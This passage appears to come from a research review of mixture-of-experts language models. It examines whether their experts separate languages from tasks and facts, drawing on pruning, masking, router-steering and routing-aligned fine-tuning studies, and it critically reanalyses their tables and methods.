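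The table compares this method with alternatives that remove the same number of experts from every layer. REAP is a published score that multiplies the router's weight by the size of the expert's output and averages the result over only the tokens the expert receives. An expert can therefore score highly even if the router rarely picks it. The numbers are xCOMET scores, in which a trained model rates translations from 0 to 1, averaged over translation to and from English for German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. The unpruned model scored 0.883.

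| Experts removed | Routing mass, quota by divergence | Routing mass, equal quotas | Koishekenov and colleagues' score | REAP | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.801 | 0.377 |
| 62.5% | 0.818 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.626 | 0.078 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.521 | 0.107 | 0.008 |

The choice of experts matters a great deal, while favouring the language-specific layers helps a little. At 75 percent, favouring those layers helped only with translation into English (0.599 compared with 0.479). For translation out of English, equal quotas did slightly better (0.508 compared with 0.475). If the extra experts in those layers mainly served to write other languages, favouring the layers should have helped with translation out of English instead.

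Martin and colleagues then made a single pruned model for all languages, using translation from English into the same four languages to choose which experts to keep. They tested it on translation to and from English for German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. For the most heavily pruned versions, they also retrained all the remaining weights on 10,000 translations generated by the original model. The table shows the loss in xCOMET compared with the original, which scored 0.942 on FLORES and 0.830 on WMT24++, a second collection of translations.

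| Experts removed | Retraining | Loss on FLORES | Loss on WMT24++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | None | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| 68.75% | None | 0.082 | 0.096 |
| 68.75% | Brief | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| 75% | Brief | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| 87.5% | Brief | 0.071 | 0.083 |

At high pruning rates, many of the failures were endless loops, malformed output or missing final answers, all of which scored zero. The translations the model did complete could still score highly. Brief retraining fixed much of this, but it worked less well for Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, which are not among the five languages in the table. The method also worked less well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the two published scores did better at high pruning rates, although at those rates every method greatly reduced the model's quality.

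In the last row of the table, each layer has only four experts left and every token uses all four, so the router no longer selects among them. Even so, translation into English lost only 0.028 on FLORES, compared with 0.114 for translation out of English. The same experts can evidently learn to process several languages, but the retraining changed all the weights, so this result doesn't show how the original model divided the work.

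### Are these experts specific to translation?

Martin and colleagues also reversed their method as a control. Removing the experts with the highest routing mass was worse than removing random ones, and keeping the most experts in the layers with the lowest divergence was worse than keeping the same number in every layer. Performance collapsed earliest when they reversed both. They conclude that the experts they kept are sufficient for translation and that many of them are also functionally important.

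The control shows that the ranking contains useful information, but not that these experts are specific to translation. An expert that the router picks very often may be necessary for almost any text. The study tested only translation, so the pruned model might be equally good at arithmetic.

Removing half the experts in the translation study may have caused little loss mainly because GPT-OSS-20B has many redundant experts. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned the same model by keeping the experts whose combined output best matched that of the full layer on a small sample of text. When the sample was general-purpose text, they could remove about half the experts and still match the original model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

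A better test would prune one copy of the model using translations and another using mathematics, then test both copies on both skills. If the skills use different experts, each copy should do well on the skill used to prune it and badly on the other. If both copies do about equally well on both skills, the experts they kept are probably general.

### One set of experts or one per language?

The translation study is more informative about whether each language has its own experts. Martin and colleagues chose experts separately for German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. With 75 percent of experts removed, each language's set contained 192. The sets for two languages had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.74, meaning they shared about 163 experts, compared with a similarity of 0.16 for random sets. About 58 percent of the experts that appeared in any of the four sets appeared in all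 four, compared with about 1 percent for random sets.

Russian, Spanish and Mandarin were not used to choose the experts, but translation to and from them held up about as well as for the four languages that were. Experts chosen for a single language also worked for others. If each language relied on its own experts, a model pruned for German should have lost the ability to translate Japanese. Martin and colleagues therefore describe the remaining experts as a shared subnetwork for translation, which also follows instructions, formats the output and keeps the text coherent.

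However, part of this overlap comes from how it was measured. The routing mass covers the whole text, including the instruction and the English passage to be translated. The passages are the same for every target language, so many of the tokens that determine the four sets are identical. In the older translation model, the decoder mostly processes the target language, and the overlap between languages there was much lower. Counting only the tokens of the translation itself would make the two studies easier to compare.

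The pruned models also keep all their attention weights, including any that are specific to Russian.

### Lithuanian as a counterexample

Salim and colleagues also found that a selection of experts made in one language can work in others. They chose which experts to keep using only English text, then tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. At moderate pruning rates, the scores were competitive with those obtained by choosing experts using text in the test language. At high rates, scores fell faster when the two languages differed. All seven languages have plenty of training text, and answering a multiple-choice question doesn't require writing in the language.

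In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) got a very different result. They used REAP to remove a quarter of the experts from every layer of four models, using English text, Lithuanian text or a mixture to choose which experts to remove. When they used English text, accuracy on Belebele fell by a median of 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, English accuracy fell only from 94.3 to 93.3 percent, while Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9 to 22.3 percent, about what guessing would give.

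Yet the sets of experts chosen with English and Lithuanian text were 90 to 94 percent the same, so the damage must come mostly from the few experts that differ. Rasymas and Kvedaras found a likely explanation in the last layers, where 55 to 72 percent of the router's choices for Lithuanian went to just eight experts, compared with 19 to 39 percent for English. Pruning with English text removed some of those eight. The pruned models often failed to stop writing, switched to English, invented word forms or got the accents on letters wrong.

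Choosing experts using Lithuanian text prevented most of this loss and never significantly reduced English comprehension. This asymmetry makes sense if English uses many experts and can lose some, while Lithuanian depends heavily on a few. Subject matter can't explain the result, because half of the models were pruned using European Parliament speeches that exist in both languages.

The Lithuanian study shows that a high overlap is weak evidence that the remaining experts don't matter. It doesn't directly contradict Martin and colleagues, who used text in four languages besides English, favoured layers with high routing divergence and tested unseen languages only if they had plenty of training text. Testing their pruned model on Lithuanian would show whether its translation subnetwork also works for a language with much less training text.

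### Experts for single facts

Factual knowledge is another skill that could have its own experts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for the experts a model needs to answer a particular question, such as which species people usually credit with the first stone tools. They relied on the fact that models often answer such a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. They put 783 questions, each in 12 to 42 languages, to Qwen3-30B-A3B and to GLM-4.5-Air, a larger MoE model, and searched for experts as follows:

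1. For each question and language, average the router's weights for each expert over the question and the model's answer.
2. Subtract the expert's average weight over all questions in that language.
3. Leave out the first and last few layers, along with experts that rank among the most heavily weighted for many questions.
4. Select the experts whose adjusted weights are significantly higher in the languages where the model answered correctly, and whose medians differ by more than a set amount. Keep at most 25 per question.

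The subtraction in step 2 prevents an expert from qualifying just because it is used heavily in one language. If its weight is 0.050 on a Bengali question and 0.048 on Bengali questions in general, its adjusted weight is only 0.002. Step 4 requires a minimum difference because the method tests thousands of experts per question. With 128 experts in each of Qwen3's 36 remaining layers, about 230 would pass a test at the 5 percent level by chance.

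The researchers then switched off the selected experts, an average of 20 in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3, and asked the question again in every language. The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those selected for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those selected for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
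| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row is the most relevant to the separation of language and knowledge. Without the experts selected for one question, the models could still answer most other questions in the same languages. This is evidence of functional independence in one direction, because removing experts important to a fact did little harm to the models' general use of a language.

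The locations of these experts are not independent evidence of separation, because steps 2 and 3 deliberately exclude experts and layers that are likely to be language-specific. The remaining experts were therefore very unlikely to be the main ones for a language. The researchers found the selected experts spread widely across the layers they searched, and most were selected for only one question.

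The experts may also not be where the fact is stored. The averages in step 1 cover the answer as well as the question, and only the correct runs are likely to contain words such as *Homo habilis*. An expert that helps write those words would pass the test even if it played no part in recalling the fact. Measuring the weights only up to the end of the question would rule this out. The researchers acknowledge that the experts could support some other step in recalling the fact.

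Finally, they selected and tested the experts on the same languages. Selecting experts using half the languages and switching them off in the other half would better test whether a fact depends on the same experts in every language. The current results suggest that it often does, but only in part. In GLM-4.5-Air, switching off the selected experts made the model fail in every language on 69 of 381 questions (18 percent). On the other questions, it could still answer correctly in at least one language, either because the fact is also encoded elsewhere or because the method missed some of the experts involved.

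## What happens when experts are switched off or favoured?

Switching off the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses mainly for one language can ruin its arithmetic in Swahili, or make it answer French questions in another language, while barely affecting most other languages. This is good evidence that some experts near the input and output matter mostly for particular languages. The evidence about the middle layers is weaker, because few experts there count as language-exclusive, so switching them off removes less. Favouring the experts the model uses for mathematics has a much smaller effect, usually an average gain of one to three percentage points outside English.

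### Masking one language's experts

After counting the language-exclusive experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Chen and colleagues tested what the model needs them for:

1. Take the experts exclusive to a language, meaning those for which it accounts for more than 40 percent of use across ten languages.
2. Choose five neighbouring layers, either the first five (0–4), five in the middle (22–26) or the last five (43–47).
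3. Mask these experts in those layers by setting their scores to −10⁹.
4. Test the model in that language and in the others.

The router still picks eight experts for every token, because the experts with the next-highest scores replace the masked ones. The model does as much computation as before, but with different weights. A large drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the replacements can't perform the same function.

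The table shows the percentage of MGSM problems the model solved in each language with that language's own exclusive experts masked.

| Language | No masking | First five layers | Middle five layers | Last five layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 82.8 |
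| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
| Mean | 84.5 | 73.1 | 83.6 | 78.4 |

The means combine very different results for different languages. Swahili and Bengali accounted for 87 percent of the total loss from early masking and 96 percent from late masking. The average for the other six languages fell by only 2.0 points with early masking and 0.3 points with late masking.

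With early masking, the model often misread the conditions of a problem and then reasoned from the wrong ones. This would be expected if, as in the three-stage picture, the first layers convert each language into a shared form. Results on XQuAD, the test of finding answers in a passage, support this less clearly. Early masking lowered the average over five languages from 61.4 to 58.3, but most of the drop came from Greek (down 9.0 points) and English (down 5.0). Scores for Arabic and Russian hardly changed.

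The figures for late masking are also uncertain. A more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives 30.4 percent for Swahili instead of 20.4, and 76.4 for Bengali instead of 72.4. Using the appendix figures would raise the mean after late masking from 78.4 percent to 80.1. Both versions show a large loss in Swahili and a smaller one in Bengali.

### The right answer in the wrong language

In French and German, by contrast, the model solved slightly more problems after late masking than before, but it almost stopped answering in the language of the question. The table shows the percentage of MGSM answers in the right language, along with the change in accuracy from the table above.

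| Language | Right language, no masking | Right language, last five layers masked | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 88.0 | 3.6 | +1.6 |
| German | 86.0 | 12.4 | +1.6 |
| Bengali | 97.6 | 24.8 | −12.4 |
| Japanese | 74.8 | 50.8 | −2.8 |
| Chinese | 95.2 | 89.2 | −2.4 |
| Spanish | 95.6 | 90.4 | −1.6 |
| Swahili | 90.8 | 85.6 | −34.4 |
| English | 98.8 | 98.8 | +1.6 |
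| Mean | 90.9 | 56.9 | −6.1 |

The French and German results are the clearest evidence in this experiment that language and task skills can be separate. French has very few exclusive experts, yet the model needs those in the last five layers to write in French, but not to solve the problem. Masking experts in the early or middle layers had almost no effect on the language of the answers, with averages of 92.0 and 90.6 percent.

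Swahili shows nearly the opposite pattern. The model kept writing in Swahili but lost almost two-thirds of its correct answers. Chen and colleagues' figures show pronounced switching to another language for Bengali but not for Swahili, although they write that it is most pronounced in low-resource languages such as these two. The late Swahili experts may contribute more to building words and sentences than to choosing the language. The pruned models in the Lithuanian study failed similarly, producing invented word forms.

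Chen and colleagues also asked the model to translate FLORES sentences into a named language. Late masking cut the share of output in the right language from 90.8 to 13.1 percent for French and from 95.7 to 21.3 percent for German. The model often failed even when it only had to repeat a sentence in the same language, so translation was not the difficulty.

### Do the masked experts serve only one language?

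On FLORES, masking one language's late experts never lowered the share for any other language by more than 3.2 points. Each language's late experts are therefore close to functionally independent in their effect on the choice of output language, at least among the eight languages tested.

The early experts are less specific. Masking the early Swahili experts lowered Bengali accuracy on MGSM by 12.0 points, and masking the early Bengali experts lowered Swahili accuracy by 20.4 points. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so shared ancestry or script probably doesn't explain the overlap. The definition of "exclusive" may partly explain it, because an expert can exceed the 40 percent threshold for two languages at once and so belong to both sets, for instance if each language accounts for 45 percent of its use. Some of these experts may handle a range of languages that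 were rare in training.

Masking the late German experts also unexpectedly reduced the share of Chinese MGSM questions answered in Chinese, from 95.2 to 68.4 percent. The same masking left Chinese at 99.4 percent on FLORES, so the drop may depend on the task or be an error in the table.

### Equal numbers of layers, unequal numbers of experts

Chen and colleagues found that masking exclusive experts in the middle layers had little effect, and they conclude that these layers work in a language-agnostic way. To make the comparison fair, they masked experts in five layers at each depth, but exclusive experts are rare in the middle layers, so they removed fewer there. They report no comparison that masks the same number of experts at each depth.

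Suppose Swahili has ten exclusive experts in each of the first five layers and one in each of the middle five. Masking would then remove 50 early experts and 5 middle ones. The losses of 48.0 and 6.8 points would average about 1 point per early expert and 1.4 per middle expert, so each middle expert would look more important. The 6.8-point loss may also have nothing to do with Swahili's own experts, since Swahili performance fell by 7.2 points when the researchers masked the *Bengali* experts in the middle layers.

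The experiment also leaves the shared experts in place. It shows that a few unusual experts in the middle layers matter little, which is compatible with shared experts doing the processing there but doesn't test it. A more direct test would mask the 20 experts used most for Swahili at each depth and compare the damage with that from masking 20 random experts. If the middle layers are language-agnostic, masking these experts there should harm every language about equally. Masking them in the outer layers should harm Swahili far more than other languages.

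In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar and colleagues found that switching off many multilingual experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, did little harm to performance. Switching off multilingual experts in the early and late layers, or task experts in the middle layers, caused a large drop. The result for task experts is more informative because they are spread fairly evenly over the layers, so their number can't easily explain the difference. But the paper gives no scores for these results, and no pattern of switching experts off improved a model.

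### Why English hardly changes

English accuracy on MGSM fell by only 0.8 points with early masking, which is two questions out of 250, and rose with late masking. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of "exclusive". The main text of Chen and colleagues' paper reports that English and Chinese have the most exclusive experts, and if so, masking should remove more from English than from most languages.

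Exclusivity measures how an expert's use is divided among languages, but it is a poor measure of how much a language depends on that expert. An expert might process 10 percent of English tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each of nine other languages. English then accounts for 53 percent of its use (0.10/0.19), so the expert is exclusive to English, but masking it affects only one English token in ten. Masking an expert that processes 90 percent of Swahili tokens affects far more of the language, even if Swahili accounts for a slightly smaller share of that expert's use.

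English also has better replacements for experts that are switched off. It uses many experts, so the next in line has probably processed plenty of English in training, while the replacement for a Swahili token may have processed almost no Swahili. The Lithuanian study found the same asymmetry when it removed experts permanently. English may also be the default output language in the last layers, as Lindsey and colleagues suggested for Claude, in which case selecting it requires no special experts. Even so, English performance fell by five points on XQuAD.

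### Steering the router towards task experts

If a model solves a problem better in English partly because it uses better experts, then pushing the router towards those experts should help in other languages. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this on three models. They used the mathematics and medicine experts they had identified from English text, and changed the router's scores only in the middle layers. Their *soft* intervention raises the score z of a chosen expert k by a fraction of the standard deviation s of all the scores for that token:

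z_k ← z_k + λ s(z)

The *hard* intervention gives the expert the highest score of all, plus a tiny random number ε to break ties:

z_k ← max(z) + ε

With λ = 0.5, the soft version raises an expert's score modestly. If the 128 scores in Qwen3 follow a bell curve, the eighth-highest is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Adding half a standard deviation would then bring in an expert that had ranked roughly 9th to 19th, but not one further down. The increase also gives a chosen expert more weight in the layer's output. The hard version activates the expert for every token. In GPT-OSS-20B, the experts activated this way included some that the router had picked for as few as about 35 percent of tokens in English mathematics.

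The table shows average accuracy over 10 languages other than English on MGSM and 14 on the medical questions in Global-MMLU.

| Model (layers steered) | MGSM: method and number of experts | MGSM: before and after (%) | Medicine: method and number of experts | Medicine: before and after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (8–35) | Soft, 22 | 76.4 → 78.0 | Hard, 23 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
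| Phi-3.5-MoE (8–17) | Soft, 12 | 57.5 → 58.9 | Soft, 2 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (4–19) | Hard, 9 | 68.9 → 71.5 | Soft, 6 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

All six averages rose, and Bandarkar and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant across languages. Of the 30 MGSM scores behind the averages, 22 rose, 3 stayed the same and 5 fell. The largest loss was for Thai in Qwen3, which fell from 84.8 to 80.4 percent, while Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B fell from 86.0 to 83.2 percent.

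The largest average gain, in GPT-OSS-20B, comes mostly from three languages. Swahili rose by 9.6 points, German by 7.6 and Russian by 5.6, while the other seven languages gained an average of only 0.5. The German gain may partly reflect answer format. Before steering, the model scored lower in German (69.2 percent) than in Telugu (71.6 percent), which is surprising if the test measures only language and arithmetic. MGSM answers counted as correct only if they matched exactly, so steering may have led the model to write more answers in the accepted format.

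English accuracy on MGSM fell in all three models, by 0.4 points in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B and by 2.4 in Phi-3.5-MoE. This fits the hypothesis, because the models already use these experts for English mathematics and favouring them further can only distort normal routing. If using the experts more always improved mathematics, English accuracy should have risen too. But English had less room to improve, with starting scores between 88.0 and 95.2 percent, and a loss of 0.4 points is a single question.

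### How much depends on the settings?

Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the threshold for selecting experts, and how strongly to favour them, separately for each model. For Qwen3, a soft intervention worked best on mathematics and a hard one on medicine, while the reverse was true for GPT-OSS-20B. No obvious principle explains this. If the researchers chose the settings that scored best on the same questions used to report the results, some of the gain of one or two points comes from picking the best of several attempts.

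The choice of layers mattered much more than these settings. When the researchers extended the steering slightly beyond the middle layers, accuracy fell instead of rising. Favouring multilingual experts in the early and late layers as well mostly cancelled the gains. These failures are evidence that the layers differ in function, because the researchers had chosen the boundaries from the routing-divergence curves, not from test scores.

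It is less clear that steering works by making a language's routing more like that of English. The method favours the same experts on every token, however much a language underuses them. If underuse is the problem, the languages that use the mathematics experts least should gain most from steering. A more direct test would measure whether steering reduces routing divergence and raises accuracy on the same questions.

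*RA-MoE* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this kind of steering on three other models and 18 combinations of task and language, and found smaller effects. The average gains were 0.2 points in OLMoE, 0.1 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.3 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These models are older, and the researchers may have tuned the method less for each, but a gain of one or two points does not seem to be general.

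### Does steering work better between related languages?

Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B-A3B towards experts that English and Chinese both use heavily, in layers 10 to 39. They raised the score of each such expert i by an amount that depends on the score itself and on W, the share of the expert's use that comes from the chosen source language:

zᵢ ← zᵢ + λ Wᵢ |zᵢ|

The best value of λ was about 0.022. With that value and a W of 0.5, a score of 5 becomes 5.055, an increase of about 1 percent. A change this small mainly affects tokens for which two experts have nearly equal scores.

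The researchers tested the method on the easiest level of PolyMath, a collection of mathematics problems in several languages. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of steering | Swahili | Bengali | French | Spanish | German | Japanese | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | +7.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Chinese | +2.4 | −1.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

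Chen and colleagues conclude that steering works best between related languages, because English helped languages in the Latin alphabet and Chinese helped Japanese. The numbers are too small to support this. Every score is a multiple of 0.8, as it would be with 125 questions, so the gain for Japanese is probably one more correct answer. German gained only from Chinese, although it is much more closely related to English. Swahili accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total gain from English, but has little in common with English apart from the alphabet.

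These results also come from the best λ tested. Accuracy fluctuated for values below 0.01 and fell sharply above 0.026, so the useful range is narrow. Steering in the early layers lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points, and steering in the late layers lowered it by 1.1 points. Steering outside the middle layers also failed in the other steering study.

### Training a model to route languages alike

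Steering applies one fixed push to every token. Training can instead adjust the model until a sentence and its translation use similar experts. Deng and colleagues did this in three stages:

1. Give the model the same problems in English and in a target language, and find those it solves only in English.
2. Find the middle layers, where routing diverges least, and up to eight experts in each that the model uses more for the task than for general text.
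3. Fine-tune the model on the target language with an extra penalty whenever its routing on the problems from stage 1 differs from the successful English routing.

The penalty compares the weights of the task experts individually and lumps all other experts together. Suppose English gives two task experts weights of 0.12 and 0.08, leaving 0.80 for the rest, while Bengali gives them 0.05 and 0.05, leaving 0.90. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of three numbers:

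0.12 ln(0.12/0.05) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.048

About 0.044 of this arises because Bengali gives the task experts half as much total weight as English does. The remaining 0.004 comes from how Bengali divides that weight between the two experts.

The table shows average accuracy over three tasks (mathematics, logic and general knowledge) and six languages.

| Model | No training (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Routing-aligned fine-tuning (%) |
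| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 26.9 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.3 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.1 | 48.7 | 51.4 |

Routing-aligned training beat ordinary fine-tuning in 53 of 54 combinations of model, task and language and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.4 points. Its gains were much more consistent than those from steering.

The choice of layers mattered here too. In Qwen1.5-MoE, mathematics scores in Bengali, Arabic and Spanish averaged 45.6 percent without the penalty, 48.7 percent with it in the middle layers and 46.0 percent with it in every layer. Including the outer layers removed most of the benefit. This may be partly because the penalty is averaged over the chosen layers, so each middle layer counts for less when all 24 are included.

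In *SARA*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar penalty, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to all the experts in the middle layers. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE on translated problems in Hindi, Nepali, Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the penalty raised Global-MMLU scores by 0.8 points for Qwen3 and 1.2 points for Phi-3.5-MoE.

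Both studies found that imitating English routing worked better than imitating the routing of other languages. Deng and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on mathematics in Japanese by 3.1 points using English routing, 1.7 using Chinese and 1.2 using Spanish. The model's mathematical ability in those three languages follows the same order. If relatedness or script were decisive, Chinese should have helped Japanese most, so these results don't support Chen and colleagues' explanation for their steering.

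### Do languages share their task experts?

Aligning the routing makes sense only if the same experts are useful for a task in every language. Deng and colleagues checked this in DeepSeek-V2-Lite by selecting mathematics experts separately for English, Chinese and Spanish. The three sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.07 for random sets. The sets for English mathematics and English general knowledge had a similarity of only 0.05. Expert selection in the middle layers therefore seems to depend much more on the task than on the language.

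Part of the overlap probably comes from digits and equations, which look the same in all three languages. Comparing the mathematics experts using only the tokens for ordinary words would remove this problem. The two tasks also differ in format as well as subject, because the general-knowledge questions are multiple-choice.

### Is the router at fault?

Deng and colleagues trained small additions to the experts' weights and froze everything else, including the routers. Routing could therefore change only because the hidden states reaching the routers changed, so these gains don't show that training corrected routers that had been sending other languages to the wrong experts.

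Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, compared the two possibilities directly. They gave four MoE models a short continual pre-training (further training on text) with 200,000 translated samples for each language. The 14 combinations of model and language covered seven languages, including Telugu, Kyrgyz and Hungarian. One version of the training added a penalty for routing a sentence differently from its English translation in the middle layers. Another used the same penalty but changed only the routers in those layers, which hold less than 0.1 percent of the parameters. The table gives the mean of the 14 average test scores.

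| Training | Mean score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 38.8 |
| Routers only, with routing penalty | 39.8 |
| All weights, without routing penalty | 41.7 |
| All weights, with routing penalty | 42.6 |

Training with the penalty beat ordinary training in 13 of the 14 combinations and matched it in the other, with a mean gain of 0.9 points and a maximum of 2.1. Changing only the routers improved on the original models by about 1 point, similar to the gain from steering, but usually did worse than ordinary training. Some of the deficit in other languages may therefore come from the routers, but most of the improvement requires changing other weights.

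In Qwen3, the penalty also made the hidden states more similar to those for English. The researchers suggest that the gains come mainly from better inputs to the routers. The experiment therefore tests shared representations at least as much as separate parameters. Penalising averaged hidden states directly worked less well, although the researchers tried this with only one small model, Marco-Nano, in two languages. For Hungarian, it lowered the average score from 37.4 to 36.9 percent, whereas the routing penalty raised it to 38.1 percent.

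In one respect, these gains are more trustworthy than those from steering, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the model's loss on separate text, not its test scores. But they compared each sentence only with its own translation. A useful control would pair each Telugu sentence with an unrelated English one. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from making the routing more like English in general, and the paired sentences would not need to match in meaning.

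## How strong is the separation in mixture-of-experts models, and what does it depend on?

The separation is partial, and further training can change it. Even in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Swahili shares only about a third of its most-used experts with English. But removing the experts chosen for Bengali also ruins the model's Telugu. Near the output, languages that use the same tokens tend to use the same experts. MoE models make the separation easier to see, but no published experiment appears to show that they separate languages more than dense models do.

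### How much do languages overlap?

*Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that each language uses most at each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows the Jaccard similarity between each language's set and the English set.

| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
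| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their members. In the middle layers, this fraction is about 60 percent for Russian and 32 percent for Swahili. The middle layers are "shared" only relative to the other layers, and for Japanese they are no more shared than the early layers.

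The researchers also ranked all 6,144 experts in the model together and compared each language's top 30. Languages with little training text shared almost no top experts with English or Chinese, which the paper calls "routing isolation". But English and Chinese also shared almost none with each other, although the model is good at both. Thirty experts are half a percent of the total, so these lists are weak evidence about how a language uses the rest.

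To test what such experts do, the researchers ran an ablation with 128 experts selected for Bengali. They favoured experts used more for Bengali than for the average language in the early and late layers, and experts used evenly across all languages in the middle layers. They trained only these experts on Bengali questions from TyDiQA, in which the model finds answers in a passage, and then removed them. Scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference.

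| Language | After training | Selected experts removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 54.2 | 1.0 |
| Telugu | 60.4 | 7.8 |
| Korean | 47.8 | 12.5 |
| Arabic | 49.2 | 26.8 |
| Russian | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| Swahili | 27.4 | 21.1 |
| Finnish | 23.4 | 19.4 |
| English | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Indonesian | 27.6 | 31.0 |

Zheng, Huang and colleagues conclude that they isolated the true language-specific part of the network. The Telugu and Korean results contradict this, since neither language is related to Bengali or uses its script. Every Latin-alphabet language in the table lost less than 7 points, while the other languages lost between 9 and 53. This may be because the tokeniser splits less common scripts into very small pieces, which some experts handle in several languages. The English result may also understate the damage, because the F1 was 24 before the removal, which suggests that the model's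 English answers rarely had the expected form.

The gains from training were not very language-specific either. Training the 128 selected experts raised the Bengali score by 2.7 points, while training 128 random ones raised it by 2.0. Training the experts selected for Indonesian on Indonesian questions raised the Russian score from 27.0 to 29.5, almost the same as the 29.6 reached by training Russian's own experts on Russian. The model probably learned mostly how to phrase its answers.

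### Training OLMoE on seven languages

Most of the models in these studies were trained mainly on English, so the separation might reflect that imbalance. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, tested this with OLMoE, a model trained on about 5 trillion mostly English tokens. They then trained it on another 35 billion tokens, drawn evenly from English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian documents. They expected the languages to move to different experts.

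Before this training, the last layer mainly separated English from the other languages, which used much the same experts. Further training spread those languages over more experts, bringing their usage entropy closer to that of English. But the average divergence between languages rose mainly in the last layers, while it barely changed in the middle layers and fell slightly in the first. In the final model, divergence was lowest in the first layer and highest near the output, rather than following the U-shape found in Qwen3.

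Balanced training reduced the divergence near the input only slightly, so it isn't the main reason the divergence is low there. Bandarkar and colleagues had already found no U-shape for most languages in the original OLMoE. The measure may contribute, because Khandelwal and colleagues left out the entropy correction that magnifies differences in early layers. But Chen and colleagues found the U-shape in Qwen3 without that correction, so the measure can't be the whole explanation. The tokeniser may matter too, since OLMoE's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and Qwen3's has about 152,000. OLMoE therefore probably splits more languages into the same small pieces, which a router near the input would treat alike.

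OLMoE is also a weak model for this test. After the further training, it answered 33 to 37 percent of Belebele questions correctly in the six languages other than English, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Its English score fell from 59 to 39 percent. If the U-shape appears only in languages that a model handles well, as Bandarkar and colleagues suggested, this experiment can't show what balanced training would do to a more capable model.

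*Towards Democratizing LLMs*, a second study that trained OLMoE further on many languages, also reports general-purpose experts in the early layers and language-specific ones in the later layers. Neither study shows what would happen if a model were trained on text balanced across languages from the start.

### Vocabulary or ancestry?

Khandelwal and colleagues then asked which languages end up with similar routing in the last layer. They added seven languages not used in the further training, including Catalan, Marathi and Urdu, which gave 91 language pairs. For each pair, they measured how many tokens the two languages share in translations of the same Bible chapters.

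Language pairs that shared more tokens had more similar routing, with a Spearman correlation of −0.56 between token overlap and routing divergence. The correlations of routing divergence with other measures were 0.46 for geography, 0.36 for phonology, 0.30 for syntax and 0.11 for language family. These are positive, presumably because the measures express distance rather than similarity.

Vocabulary is therefore the best predictor of the five, but its lead over geography is modest. The pairs are not independent, since each language appears in 13 of them. Language family may be a very weak predictor partly because 11 of the 14 languages are Indo-European.

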